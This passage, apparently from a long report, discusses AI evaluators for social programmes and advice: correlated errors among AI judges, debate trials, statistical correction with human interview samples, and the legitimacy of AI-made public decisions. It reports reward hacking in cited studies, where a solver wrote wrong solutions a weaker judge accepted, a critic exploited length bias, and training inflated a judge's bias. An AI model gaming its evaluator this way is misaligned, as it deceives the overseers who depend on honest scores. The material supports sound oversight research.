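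Scoring philosophical arguments closely resembles what an AI evaluator would do on a disputed question, so this is some of the most direct evidence for the objection. However, the summary gives no figures, and the improvement in test design suggests a lag rather than a fixed limit, though it is hard to say how long the lag will be. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Its data mostly cover programming and mathematics, so we know least about progress on the tasks that the objection is about.

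The word "only" in the second step is therefore too strong, but reliability on checkable tasks is a poor predictor of reliability on tasks that are hard to check. In Merrill and colleagues' simulated worlds, more capable models made better forecasts at the shortest horizon and worse ones at the longest.

### When nobody knows whether the signals track the outcome

Waiting will end this ignorance for outcomes that are merely late, but not for the teacher's other career or for a dispute over what the course is for, which no measurement can settle.

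Ignorance also doesn't make an evaluator's approval worthless. Suppose half of all proposed courses would help their participants in the long run. A useful evaluator approves 80% of the helpful courses and 40% of the others, so its approval raises the chance that a course is helpful from 50% to 67%. A useless one approves 60% of each. If the council thinks its evaluator is equally likely to be useful or useless, approval should still raise its estimate to 58%:

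(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) / [(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6)] = 0.7/1.2 ≈ 0.58.

Approval would be no evidence that a course helps if the evaluator were as likely to be misleading as useful, where a misleading evaluator approves 40% of the helpful courses and 80% of the others. Those odds seem too pessimistic for ordinary proposals. They are much more plausible once training providers have spent a few years rewriting their proposals to win approval, because providers with weak courses have the most to gain from rewriting.

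### Ten judges with the same blind spot

The council might hope to make up for one evaluator's weaknesses by asking ten. This works only as far as the ten make different mistakes. If every judge is equally error-prone and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average verdict of n judges is as informative as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. When ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten. When ρ is 1, they count as one.

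Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ between ten judges on 1,133 pairs of answers, each with a trusted verdict on which was better. The judges were five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

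Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on a smaller set of pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models didn't seem to help, since strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models.

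Suppose each of ten judges is wrong in 20% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in a million times. Now suppose that all ten are wrong together in 5% of cases because of a shared blind spot, and that the rest of their mistakes are independent. This gives an error correlation of 0.21, the same as in the study. The ten are unanimously wrong in 5% of cases and unanimously right in about 17%, so a unanimous verdict is wrong 5/(5 + 17), or 23%, of the time, slightly more often than a single judge.

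A majority vote still helps, because it removes most of the independent mistakes and is wrong in only about 5% of cases. Adding more judges can't reduce that 5%, however. If the judges share a blind spot for a type of question, such as whether trainees took jobs from other residents, ten judges will do no better on that question than one.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted verdicts. Suppose 4% of those verdicts are wrong and each strong judge disagrees with 8% of all the verdicts. The judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.4, even if their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random labelling mistakes barely changed the result for the small models, but those models make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels hardly matter.

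*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with typed decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training or unstated conventions among the human raters could explain this, and the researchers say their data can't separate the two explanations.

Shared errors also affect which models a judge prefers. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. If a company uses one model to grade a similar one, the score is therefore likely to be too high.

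Adding weak judges to a panel of strong ones can help, but less so when the weak judges make many errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong and small models had almost unrelated errors, and adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the majority verdict's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%.

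### Judging an answer and breaking it into steps

One reply to the objection is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication. An evaluator could therefore reliably judge answers to questions it couldn't have answered itself.

This is clearly true of many mathematical problems, but much less true of the council's and the teacher's questions. To judge a forecast of the course's ten-year effect, an evaluator needs to know roughly what a good forecaster knows. It can still reject some bad answers without knowing the right one, such as a forecast that ignores the applicants who lost the lottery. This helps, but an answer with no detectable flaw may still be wrong.

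Breaking an argument into steps makes flaws easier to find. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which models work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Clay's *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026) describes a prototype, Pensatura, that does something similar for philosophy. It records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which people can dispute. If an argument can be formalized, Pensatura uses the proof checker Lean to test whether the conclusion follows.

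The advice to the teacher might depend on four claims:

- Leaving now would cut her pension by a tenth.
- She could return to teaching if she changed her mind.
- She would enjoy accountancy less than she expects.
- Her possible gains aren't worth those risks.

The company can check the first against the scheme's rules and the second against recruitment figures. The third is a prediction that nobody can test unless she leaves, and the fourth is mostly for her to decide. Lean could confirm that the advice follows from the four claims, but not that they are true. The method usefully separates the checkable part of the question from the rest. But a report that "two of four steps are verified" could make the advice look better supported than it is, because the advice depends mostly on the other two. Checking the stated steps also won't reveal a missing one, such as her husband's plan to move abroad.

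### What trials of debate have found

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge only has to follow the exchange, not find the flaws alone. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps judges correct their judgments, using claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half began with a false belief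 about the general topic.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma changed by clearly more than chance would explain. People didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which suggests that the opposing argument matters. But there were only two options, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When people were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

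Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly change the accuracy of any panel. Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. This is some evidence against the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell, at least when the judges are copies of one another.

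Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a weaker Gemini model judge a stronger one's solutions to mathematics problems. When the stronger model, the solver, trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers then added a critic, a copy of the stronger model that argued against each solution and received a reward of one minus the solver's. The judge's ability to recognize wrong answers stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap.

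The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward length. Without a word limit, its critiques became longer and longer, and it won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it can cut off useful explanations. They think debate training will probably lead to similar exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

A critic can point to the wrong line in a mathematical solution. It can also raise a consideration that the teacher's adviser missed, but it knows no more than the adviser about how the teacher would feel after five years as an accountant. In the earlier trials that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped most reliably when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge couldn't read. In the teacher's case, neither debater has the missing information because it doesn't exist yet.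 Debate may also become less dependable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate worked best, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

### What is left of the objection

For delayed outcomes, a track record can mostly answer the objection. The objection doesn't hold for an evaluator that has correctly predicted the long-run effects of similar programmes, but it is a good reason to distrust one tested only on next month's figures. For unobserved outcomes, there can be good grounds to trust an evaluator's estimates of group averages, but however accurate those are, its verdict on the individual teacher remains untested.

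The objection holds up best for disputed outcomes, but it takes a different form there because these outcomes have no correct answer that a checkable signal could lead the evaluator away from. The danger is that the evaluator adopts, without saying so, the standard its raters happened to share, and that other models agree because their raters shared it too. Ten evaluators could then all call the course a success because wages rose, and none would mention that some councillors wanted it to help people whom employers turn away.

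Researchers could test the dispute over delayed outcomes without waiting ten years, because some trials that began around 2017 will have ten-year results in 2027. Suppose researchers find 40 such trials whose early results are public, and seal AI evaluators' predictions before the late results come out. Suppose also that the late effect turns out much as the early results suggested in 30 trials, and fades or reverses in the other 10. Projecting the early results forward would do well on the 30 and badly on the 10.

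If the evaluators had identified most of those 10 in advance, with few false alarms among the 30, that would be strong evidence against the objection, because it would mean that evaluators trained largely on quick checks could tell when a quick check was misleading. If each new generation instead improved at mathematics, coding and short-term forecasting but did no better than simple projection on the 10, defenders of AI evaluators would have little argument left for using them over long horizons. Even a good result would show that the models can judge how a programme's effects last, not that they can forecast the next ten years, because their training data would already cover what happened to the economy after 2017.

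## Correcting AI judgments with a small sample of careful human evaluations

A biased AI judge can still be useful if somebody measures its bias. The company behind the career assistant could have an AI judge read every conversation, interview some users at length, and use the interviews to correct the judge's overall figure. The interviewed users are a reference sample, a small, randomly chosen set of cases that receives the most careful evaluation available. The method is statistically sound, but it usually reduces the number of interviews needed only modestly, and the correction can quickly go out of date once the company trains its assistant on the judge's scores.

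### How the correction works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name and extended it to many kinds of estimate. For a simple average it is the same as the "difference estimator", which survey statisticians already used:

corrected estimate = average of f over all cases − average of (f − Y) over the reference sample.

Here f is the AI's verdict on a case and Y is the careful verdict, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second average estimates the AI's bias. With N cases in total and n in the reference sample, the standard error is approximately

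√[Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N].

Suppose the AI judge finds that 72% of 10,000 conversations served the user. The company interviews the users from a random 200 of them.

| | Interview: served the user | Interview: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: served the user | 106 | 38 | 144 |
| AI: did not | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

The AI was too favourable in 19% of the 200 cases and too harsh in 4%, so its bias is 15 percentage points and the corrected figure is 72 − 15 = 57%. The variance of f − Y is 0.19 + 0.04 − 0.15² = 0.2075, and the standard error is

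√(0.2075/200 + 0.2016/10,000) = 0.0325.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times this standard error on either side, which gives 57% plus or minus 6.4 points. The interviews alone also give 57%, with a margin of 6.9 points, so adding 10,000 AI verdicts narrowed the margin by only half a point.

The two estimates are equal because the AI happened to approve of 72% of the sample as well. The AI's verdicts help show whether the sample is representative. If the AI had approved of 76%, the 200 conversations would probably have been better than average, and the correction would have lowered the estimate to 53%.

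### Why the gain is often small

The original formula can do worse than the interviews alone if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the AI's verdicts a weight λ:

corrected estimate = interview average + λ × (AI average over all cases − AI average over the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI's judgments. The best value is Cov(f, Y)/[(1 + n/N) Var(f)], which is 0.58 in the example. The company can estimate this value from the sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the AI is biased.

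The table shows the same example with other judges, still with 200 interviews and a result of 57%. The last column is the number of interviews needed to get the same precision without AI.

| Judge | Too favourable | Too harsh | Margin, original method | Margin, best weight | Equivalent interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 72% at random | 31% | 16% | 9.3 | 6.9 | 200 |
| The company's judge | 19% | 4% | 6.4 | 5.8 | 280 |
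| Same bias, but never too harsh | 15% | 0% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 400 |
| Better judge | 5% | 2% | 3.8 | 3.6 | 720 |

The first three judges all have a bias of 15 points, but some are much more useful than others. The company can subtract a constant bias, so the harm comes from errors that vary unpredictably from case to case.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives an upper limit on how much any such method can gain from AI judgments. If ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the careful ones, the AI can multiply the effective size of the reference sample by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many cases it judges. The company's judge has a correlation of 0.54, so its limit is about 1.4.

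A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. If 95% of conversations serve the user and a judge approves a random 95% of all conversations, its verdicts will match the interviews about 90% of the time but provide no information about which conversations served the user.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the gain can't exceed a factor of two when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the assistant's answers are good. This limit doesn't apply to the company yet, because its judge is right 77% of the time and its assistant only 57%. If the assistant improves until it serves 90% of users well, a judge that is right 85% of the time can at most double the value of the interviews. In the paper's experiments with 2024 models, the gain nearly always stayed below two, even when a stronger model judged a somewhat weaker one.

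Still, a small gain can be worthwhile when it costs little. At $7 per 1,000 judgments, the AI's verdicts would cost about $70, or somewhat more for long transcripts, whereas 80 extra interviews would probably cost thousands of dollars.

### Choosing the reference sample

The company has to draw the sample at random from the same conversations that the AI judges. Getting people to take part is harder. Suppose only 120 of the 200 users agree to an interview, and the AI approved 80% of their conversations but only 60% of the conversations from the 80 who declined. The people who agreed then seem to have had better experiences, so their interviews alone would make the assistant look too good. Offering to pay the 80 for their time and asking them again would help more than replacing them with volunteers. The company can also adjust for the AI's verdicts, but this won't remove differences that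 the AI can't detect.

The judge must also be independent of the sample. If an engineer rewrites its prompt until the judge agrees with these 200 interviews, its errors will be smaller in the sample than elsewhere. The company should use one set of interviews to improve the judge and another to correct its judgments.

For a margin of 3 points, the company would need about 1,050 interviews without AI, 770 with its present judge and 300 with the better one. These numbers are for the overall figure. If a tenth of the conversations are about careers, a random sample of 200 will include only about 20 of those, which gives a margin of around 22 points. The judge may also be more biased about careers than about recipes. A company that cares about questions like the teacher's should interview more people who asked about careers, then weight the results so that careers don't count for too much in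 the overall figure.

Even an accurate correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. If the AI judge approved of the teacher's conversation, the company can infer from the table only that an interview would have about a 74% chance of confirming the verdict, since interviews did so in 106 of 144 cases.

### When an old correction stops working

Interviews are expensive, so the company will want to reuse the correction. Suppose the AI judge approves only 60% of conversations in the next quarter and nobody does new interviews. Three reasonable ways to reuse the old interviews give very different answers.

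| What the company assumes has stayed the same | Estimate for the new quarter |
|---|---|
| The AI's overall bias of 15 points | 45% |
| The AI's error rates: it approves 93% of conversations that served the user and 44% of those that didn't | 32% |
| What a verdict means: 74% of approved conversations and 14% of rejected ones served the user | 50% |

The second method comes from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, who adapt a formula from medical screening:

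corrected estimate = (share the AI approves − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate).

This correction remains valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the AI's verdict depends only on whether the answer is good. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) compares this assumption with the one in the table's last row and shows that both can hold only if the true share hasn't changed or the AI is never wrong.

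They suggest choosing an assumption based on which way causation runs. A burned field looks different from space because it burned, so there is some reason to expect the error rates of a satellite measurement to stay the same elsewhere. Phone records only predict how much a family spends, and in such cases they would start by assuming that a given prediction keeps its meaning elsewhere. The AI judge reads a transcript written before the user acts on the advice, which seems closer to the phone records and favours 50%. But if the company has released a new assistant that sounds warmer, the same verdict may no longer mean the same thing. Conducting new interviews is much safer than relying on any of these assumptions.

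Reusing a correction to compare two assistants is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of two AI judges put it about 12 points behind. A correction shared between the models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 or 22 points behind, depending on the judge. Correcting each model with its own labels worked better, but still not well. The weighted method from *PPI++* correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 14 points. The formula that Lee and colleagues use gave intervals far too wide to show which model was ahead.

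The judges in that case could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this with J, the true approval rate minus the false approval rate. J was 0.09 or 0.18 for Gemma and 0.38 or 0.53 for Qwen, compared with 0.49 in the company's example. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. This is good advice but not sufficient, because the shared correction also gave misleading results on mathematics questions, where the warning signs were much milder.

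A judge that is usually right can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models also get those 80 right, plus 5 more for the first model and 15 more for the second. The judge marks these additional right answers wrong and the models' wrong answers right, so it scores the first model at 95% and the second at 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, as well as some it gets wrong.

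Newer assistants can also make the judge itself less accurate. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on older models' answers to mathematics problems and tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy in all nine.

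### What happens when the AI's score becomes the goal

A correction is least likely to last when someone is trying to raise the score the AI judge gives. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The human evaluations measure the average bias at one moment, and training an assistant to score higher can then increase that bias.

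Suppose that after such training the AI judge approves of 85% of conversations. Subtracting the old 15 points gives 70%, which looks like a gain of 13 points. The company then interviews 200 more users and finds that the assistant served only 55% of them. The AI is now too favourable in 33% of cases and too harsh in 3%, so its bias has doubled to 30 points. The 13-point gain appeared only because the company reused the old correction. With the new one, the figure moves from 57% to 55%, a change well within the margin of error.

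The training has also made the judge less informative, lowering its correlation with the interviews from 0.54 to 0.30. Its verdicts used to improve the estimate as much as about 80 extra interviews would, and now they improve it only as much as about 20 would. Re-estimating the judge's bias still corrects the company's figure, but it doesn't make the verdicts as informative as they were.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this kind of divergence as a warning sign. Every 20 training steps, both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family graded the answers. A judge with a fixed bias would be wrong by a constant amount, so its score couldn't rise while the stronger judge's score fell. The company can't interview people every 20 steps, but it could use a second AI judge for frequent checks and interview a fresh random sample before each release. It should keep those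 interviews out of training and out of decisions about the training team's pay.

This can happen even if nobody is gaming the score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reviews research on predictions that change what they predict, and stresses that merely putting a model into use can cause such a change. For example, if the company advertises a high score, users may ask fewer questions before following the assistant's advice, and the judge will then be scoring a different kind of conversation.

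Repeated training also makes the margins of error harder to calculate. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems that developers repeatedly retrain, with new careful labels in every round. Sampling errors in one round affect the next version of the system, and therefore the data it produces. In the paper's experiments, margins that counted only the latest round's sampling error could be much too small.

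### Predicting what a careful evaluation would find

In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, proposed a similar division of labour. He imagined a reviewer whose ratings of research papers many people trust, but who has too many to read. Forecasters give a probability distribution for the score from 1 to 10 that she would assign to each of 100 papers. At the end of the month she reviews ten of them, chosen at random. Comparing her scores with the forecasts shows which forecasters to trust, and everyone uses the forecasts for the other 90 papers. After enough rounds, developers could also train AI systems to make the forecasts.

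Reviewing a random ten of the 100 papers lets the reviewer spend 40 hours on each instead of four, for the same total of 400 hours. Like occasional truth checks in peer prediction, the random reviews give forecasters a reason to be careful with every paper. Prediction-powered inference doesn't reward accuracy, but it can use the same reviews to correct the forecasters' average because the ten papers are a random sample, although ten is too few for much precision.

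The company could ask an AI evaluator for the probability that a conversation would be judged helpful in an interview, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. This would probably make the correction more precise, since Dorner and colleagues found that probabilities consistently gave larger gains than yes-or-no verdicts.

Gooen saw several difficulties. Forecasters could save the reviewer time by writing up arguments, but those arguments might also sway her. She could review the papers with the most doubtful forecasts instead of ten chosen at random, but forecasters might then neglect papers they didn't expect her to choose. Choosing papers this way would also spoil the correction, because they would no longer represent the rest.

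The proposal can also cover long horizons. Gooen's later note, *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, gives the example of forecasting what a trusted judge will conclude ten years from now about how much a policy raised GDP. Gooen suspects that organizers can put less effort into the final evaluation. They may need fewer evaluations, but each one has to be good, because forecasters will learn to predict the judge's mistakes too.

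### When there is nothing to sample

These methods work only if someone can carefully evaluate at least a few cases. Dell and Rambachan consider the situation where no one can, so researchers have to make assumptions about how the AI behaves, and its judgments can depend on choices that ought not to matter. When different models and prompts sorted 10,000 bills from the US Congress by subject, statistical estimates based on the results differed in size and sometimes in sign.

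Using several AI judges would solve the problem if their errors were unrelated. With three judges and yes-or-no verdicts, there are seven unknowns (the true share of yeses and two error rates for each judge), and the frequencies of the different verdict combinations give seven equations. But Dell and Rambachan found strongly related errors in the bills and in speeches on immigration. They suggest reporting a range of answers instead, along with how closely related the errors would have to be to overturn the conclusion. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it may be too wide to help anyone decide.

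Borrowing careful measurements from somewhere else is also risky. Dell and Rambachan describe a test of satellite-based predictions of 115 social and environmental measures. The predictions explained 44% of the variation in the typical measure when the test places were chosen at random, but only 22% when the test places were far from those used for training. A city that uses another city's interviews to correct its own AI judge could have the same problem.

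Even a perfect reference sample can only correct the AI's estimate toward what the careful evaluation would have found. If people in interviews tend to defend advice they have already followed, more interviews will produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. The company can apply the same correction again if it has a better measurement for a few cases. Suppose it follows up with 50 of the 200 users after two years and finds that the interviews were too favourable in seven cases and too harsh in one. That lowers the estimate by another 12 points, to 45%, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. About three quarters of the remaining variance comes from having only 50 follow-ups, so adding follow-ups would reduce the uncertainty much more than improving the AI judge.

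## Who may delegate judgments about society to AI evaluators

Suppose the city's evaluator has passed every test so far. It has predicted the long-run effects of past courses well, and fresh interviews limit its bias. The council still has to ask whether it may let the evaluator decide which courses continue. Residents might refuse to accept such a decision, and they might be right to refuse even if it is a good one. The strength of their case depends mostly on how much authority the council delegates.

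### Acceptance and the right to it

Writers on politics use "legitimacy" in two senses. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses it for a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who exercise the power do so rightfully. Philosophers more often mean that the power meets certain standards, whatever people believe. Surveys can measure the belief, but judging whether the standards are right and whether a given evaluator meets them requires argument.

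People's trust in an AI evaluator may not match its fairness. Residents might trust a biased evaluator because its reports look official, or reject a fair one because they dislike computers. Abiri's main example is social media. The platforms let far more people publish and organize, but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech.

### Three kinds of delegation

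| What the evaluator does | Example | What the council still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | It estimates each course's effect on earnings before the vote | Whether to renew each course |
| Triggers a decision | Any course that scores below 60 loses its funding | The goal, the pass mark and the exceptions |
| Defines success | It infers from residents' comments what courses should achieve, then scores them on that | Little, except whether to use the evaluator at all |

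Using an AI evaluator is easiest to defend when it only gives advice, because councillors can reject the advice and voters know whom to blame. When its score triggers the decision, a mistake takes effect unless somebody stops it, so a provider that scores just below the cutoff has a much stronger claim to an explanation and an appeal. Futarchy would also trigger decisions this way. Voters would choose the measure of welfare, and market prices would trigger the adoption of laws.

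The strongest objection is to letting an AI evaluator define success. Councillors could know every course's effects exactly and still disagree about what the courses are for, and a good forecasting record gives the evaluator no special standing to settle that disagreement.

An evaluator that is only supposed to advise can also end up deciding in practice. A council that has followed its advice 50 times in a row may have stopped considering it. To check, councillors could agree to let staff occasionally put a deliberately bad recommendation in their papers and correct it before it takes effect. If they approve nine out of ten of these, the evaluator is in effect making the decisions.

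### Why knowing best does not put anyone in charge

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He asks in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may operate on you mainly because you consented, but most people have never consented to their government.

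He argues that a government may coerce people only on grounds acceptable to every reasonable point of view, leaving aside the crazy and the vicious. A claim to expertise can be true and still fail this test. Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, atheists could reasonably doubt it. Similarly, a citizen asked to defer to economists could reasonably worry that economists share some bias nobody has thought to look for. There is evidence to support this worry about AI evaluators, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

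Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. A coin toss is perfectly fair, but few people would accept it as a way to make laws. His model is the jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer and all reasonable people can see that they do. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he adds that there is sometimes a satisfactory answer to what makes someone boss. An AI evaluator might therefore have a place in a procedure that residents have reason to accept, as expert witnesses do in a trial.

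Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, replies that the objections that fail epistocracy on Estlund's test would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. If he is right, the council can't reject an evaluator merely because some reasonable residents doubt it. But residents who doubt a council can vote it out, which they can't do with a model. As a compromise, the philosopher Anne Jeffrey suggests that expert institutions may issue directives if these leave citizens several workable options. The evaluator could, for example, present three affordable sets of courses and describe whom each would help.

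### Reasons that citizens can assess

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, worries more about whether anyone can follow the reasoning than about who has the expertise. "Algocracy" is Danaher's term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, an algorithm stores goods wherever there is shelf space, which is efficient but means workers need the algorithm to find anything.

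Danaher doubts that human review is a sufficient remedy. Reviewers can't check a system that nobody understands. If only specialists understand it, everyone else has to trust them, which raises Estlund's problem again. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. On that view, using an opaque estimate to inform a vote may be legitimate, but closing a course because of an opaque score may violate those rights or duties.

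Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who exercise power must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen that they do so properly. They owe this to the whole political community, not only to the person affected. This standard is more achievable than a full understanding of the model. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. A constable who orders you to pick up litter can't show that she has any authority, and Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to give her any.

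Such an explanation should show which rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a small change in the input would have changed the result, and who authorized each step. It doesn't have to describe the model's billions of parameters. An AI judge's own account of its reasons is a poor substitute, because such accounts have omitted labels that were shown to influence the judgment.

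Lazar's example of what goes wrong is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It averaged people's income over time. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging would give her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have been earning while she claimed. This rule had no legal basis. Anyone could have understood it if the government had explained it, so in Danaher's terms the problem was not that the system was too complex for people to follow.

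Some people would accept less explanation in return for more accuracy, as patients do when they take a drug that works for unknown reasons. Lazar answers that trials can verify the drug, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors want the same result. Public uses of AI often lack all three conditions. Hard-to-measure outcomes make verification difficult, so an evaluator with a good record on ten-year results can probably be used with less explanation than one with no record.

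Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers what should happen when people reject the explanation they get for a decision. If a bank's standards always prevail over a loan applicant's, explaining the decision achieves nothing, but if the applicant's always prevail, one stubborn person can block a fair system. Binns proposes that decision-makers rely on standards that all reasonable people could accept. A justification such as "Similar people earned more after this course" would probably qualify. A rule favouring applicants who use capital letters correctly, which some online lenders have taken as a sign of creditworthiness, would be harder to defend, even if it predicted well.

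### The case for delegating

The council's present advisers would also fail many of these tests. Nobody elected the consultant who reviews its courses, and she may not know why one interview impressed her more than another. Lazar reasonably answers that institutions can explain their procedures and evidence without knowing what anyone was thinking. But by that reasoning, an AI evaluator could also meet the standard.

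Opposition councillors can also rerun a published model with a different goal, or change only the training provider's name and see whether the score changes, which no consultant can let them do. This extends Porter's argument that numerical rules are valuable because outsiders can check them. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's related argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but warns that programmers can build the same bias into the system.

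Rerunning an evaluator requires the exact model, the prompt and the case files. If a city rents its model, the company may have withdrawn it by then. The case files contain private information, so opponents might have to work with anonymized versions. Publishing these materials would also make it easier for training providers to game the score. The council could publish everything just after the deadline for proposals, but it would then need a somewhat different evaluator the following year.

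### What people say they would accept

Experiments on public opinion roughly follow the order in the table. In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about European Union decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. People thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and results of joint decisions no worse, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so attitudes may well have changed.

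In a later experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch told 1,850 Germans about public deliberation run either by AI or by people. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected lower quality. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that reluctance was greatest among people already sceptical of AI, and that the study did not test what an AI system produces. Even if the AI does excellent work, its summary of "what residents want" will leave out sceptics who choose not to take part.

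### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of actual output is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The team built a system of language models, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that writes statements for a group to endorse. The system comes close to the third kind of delegation because it is designed to find out what the group jointly wants.

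1. About five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts 16 statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system keeps the winner of this simulated election. It repeats the process to produce four statements, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains.
3. The people rank the four statements and write criticisms of the winner.
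4. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the people rank those too.

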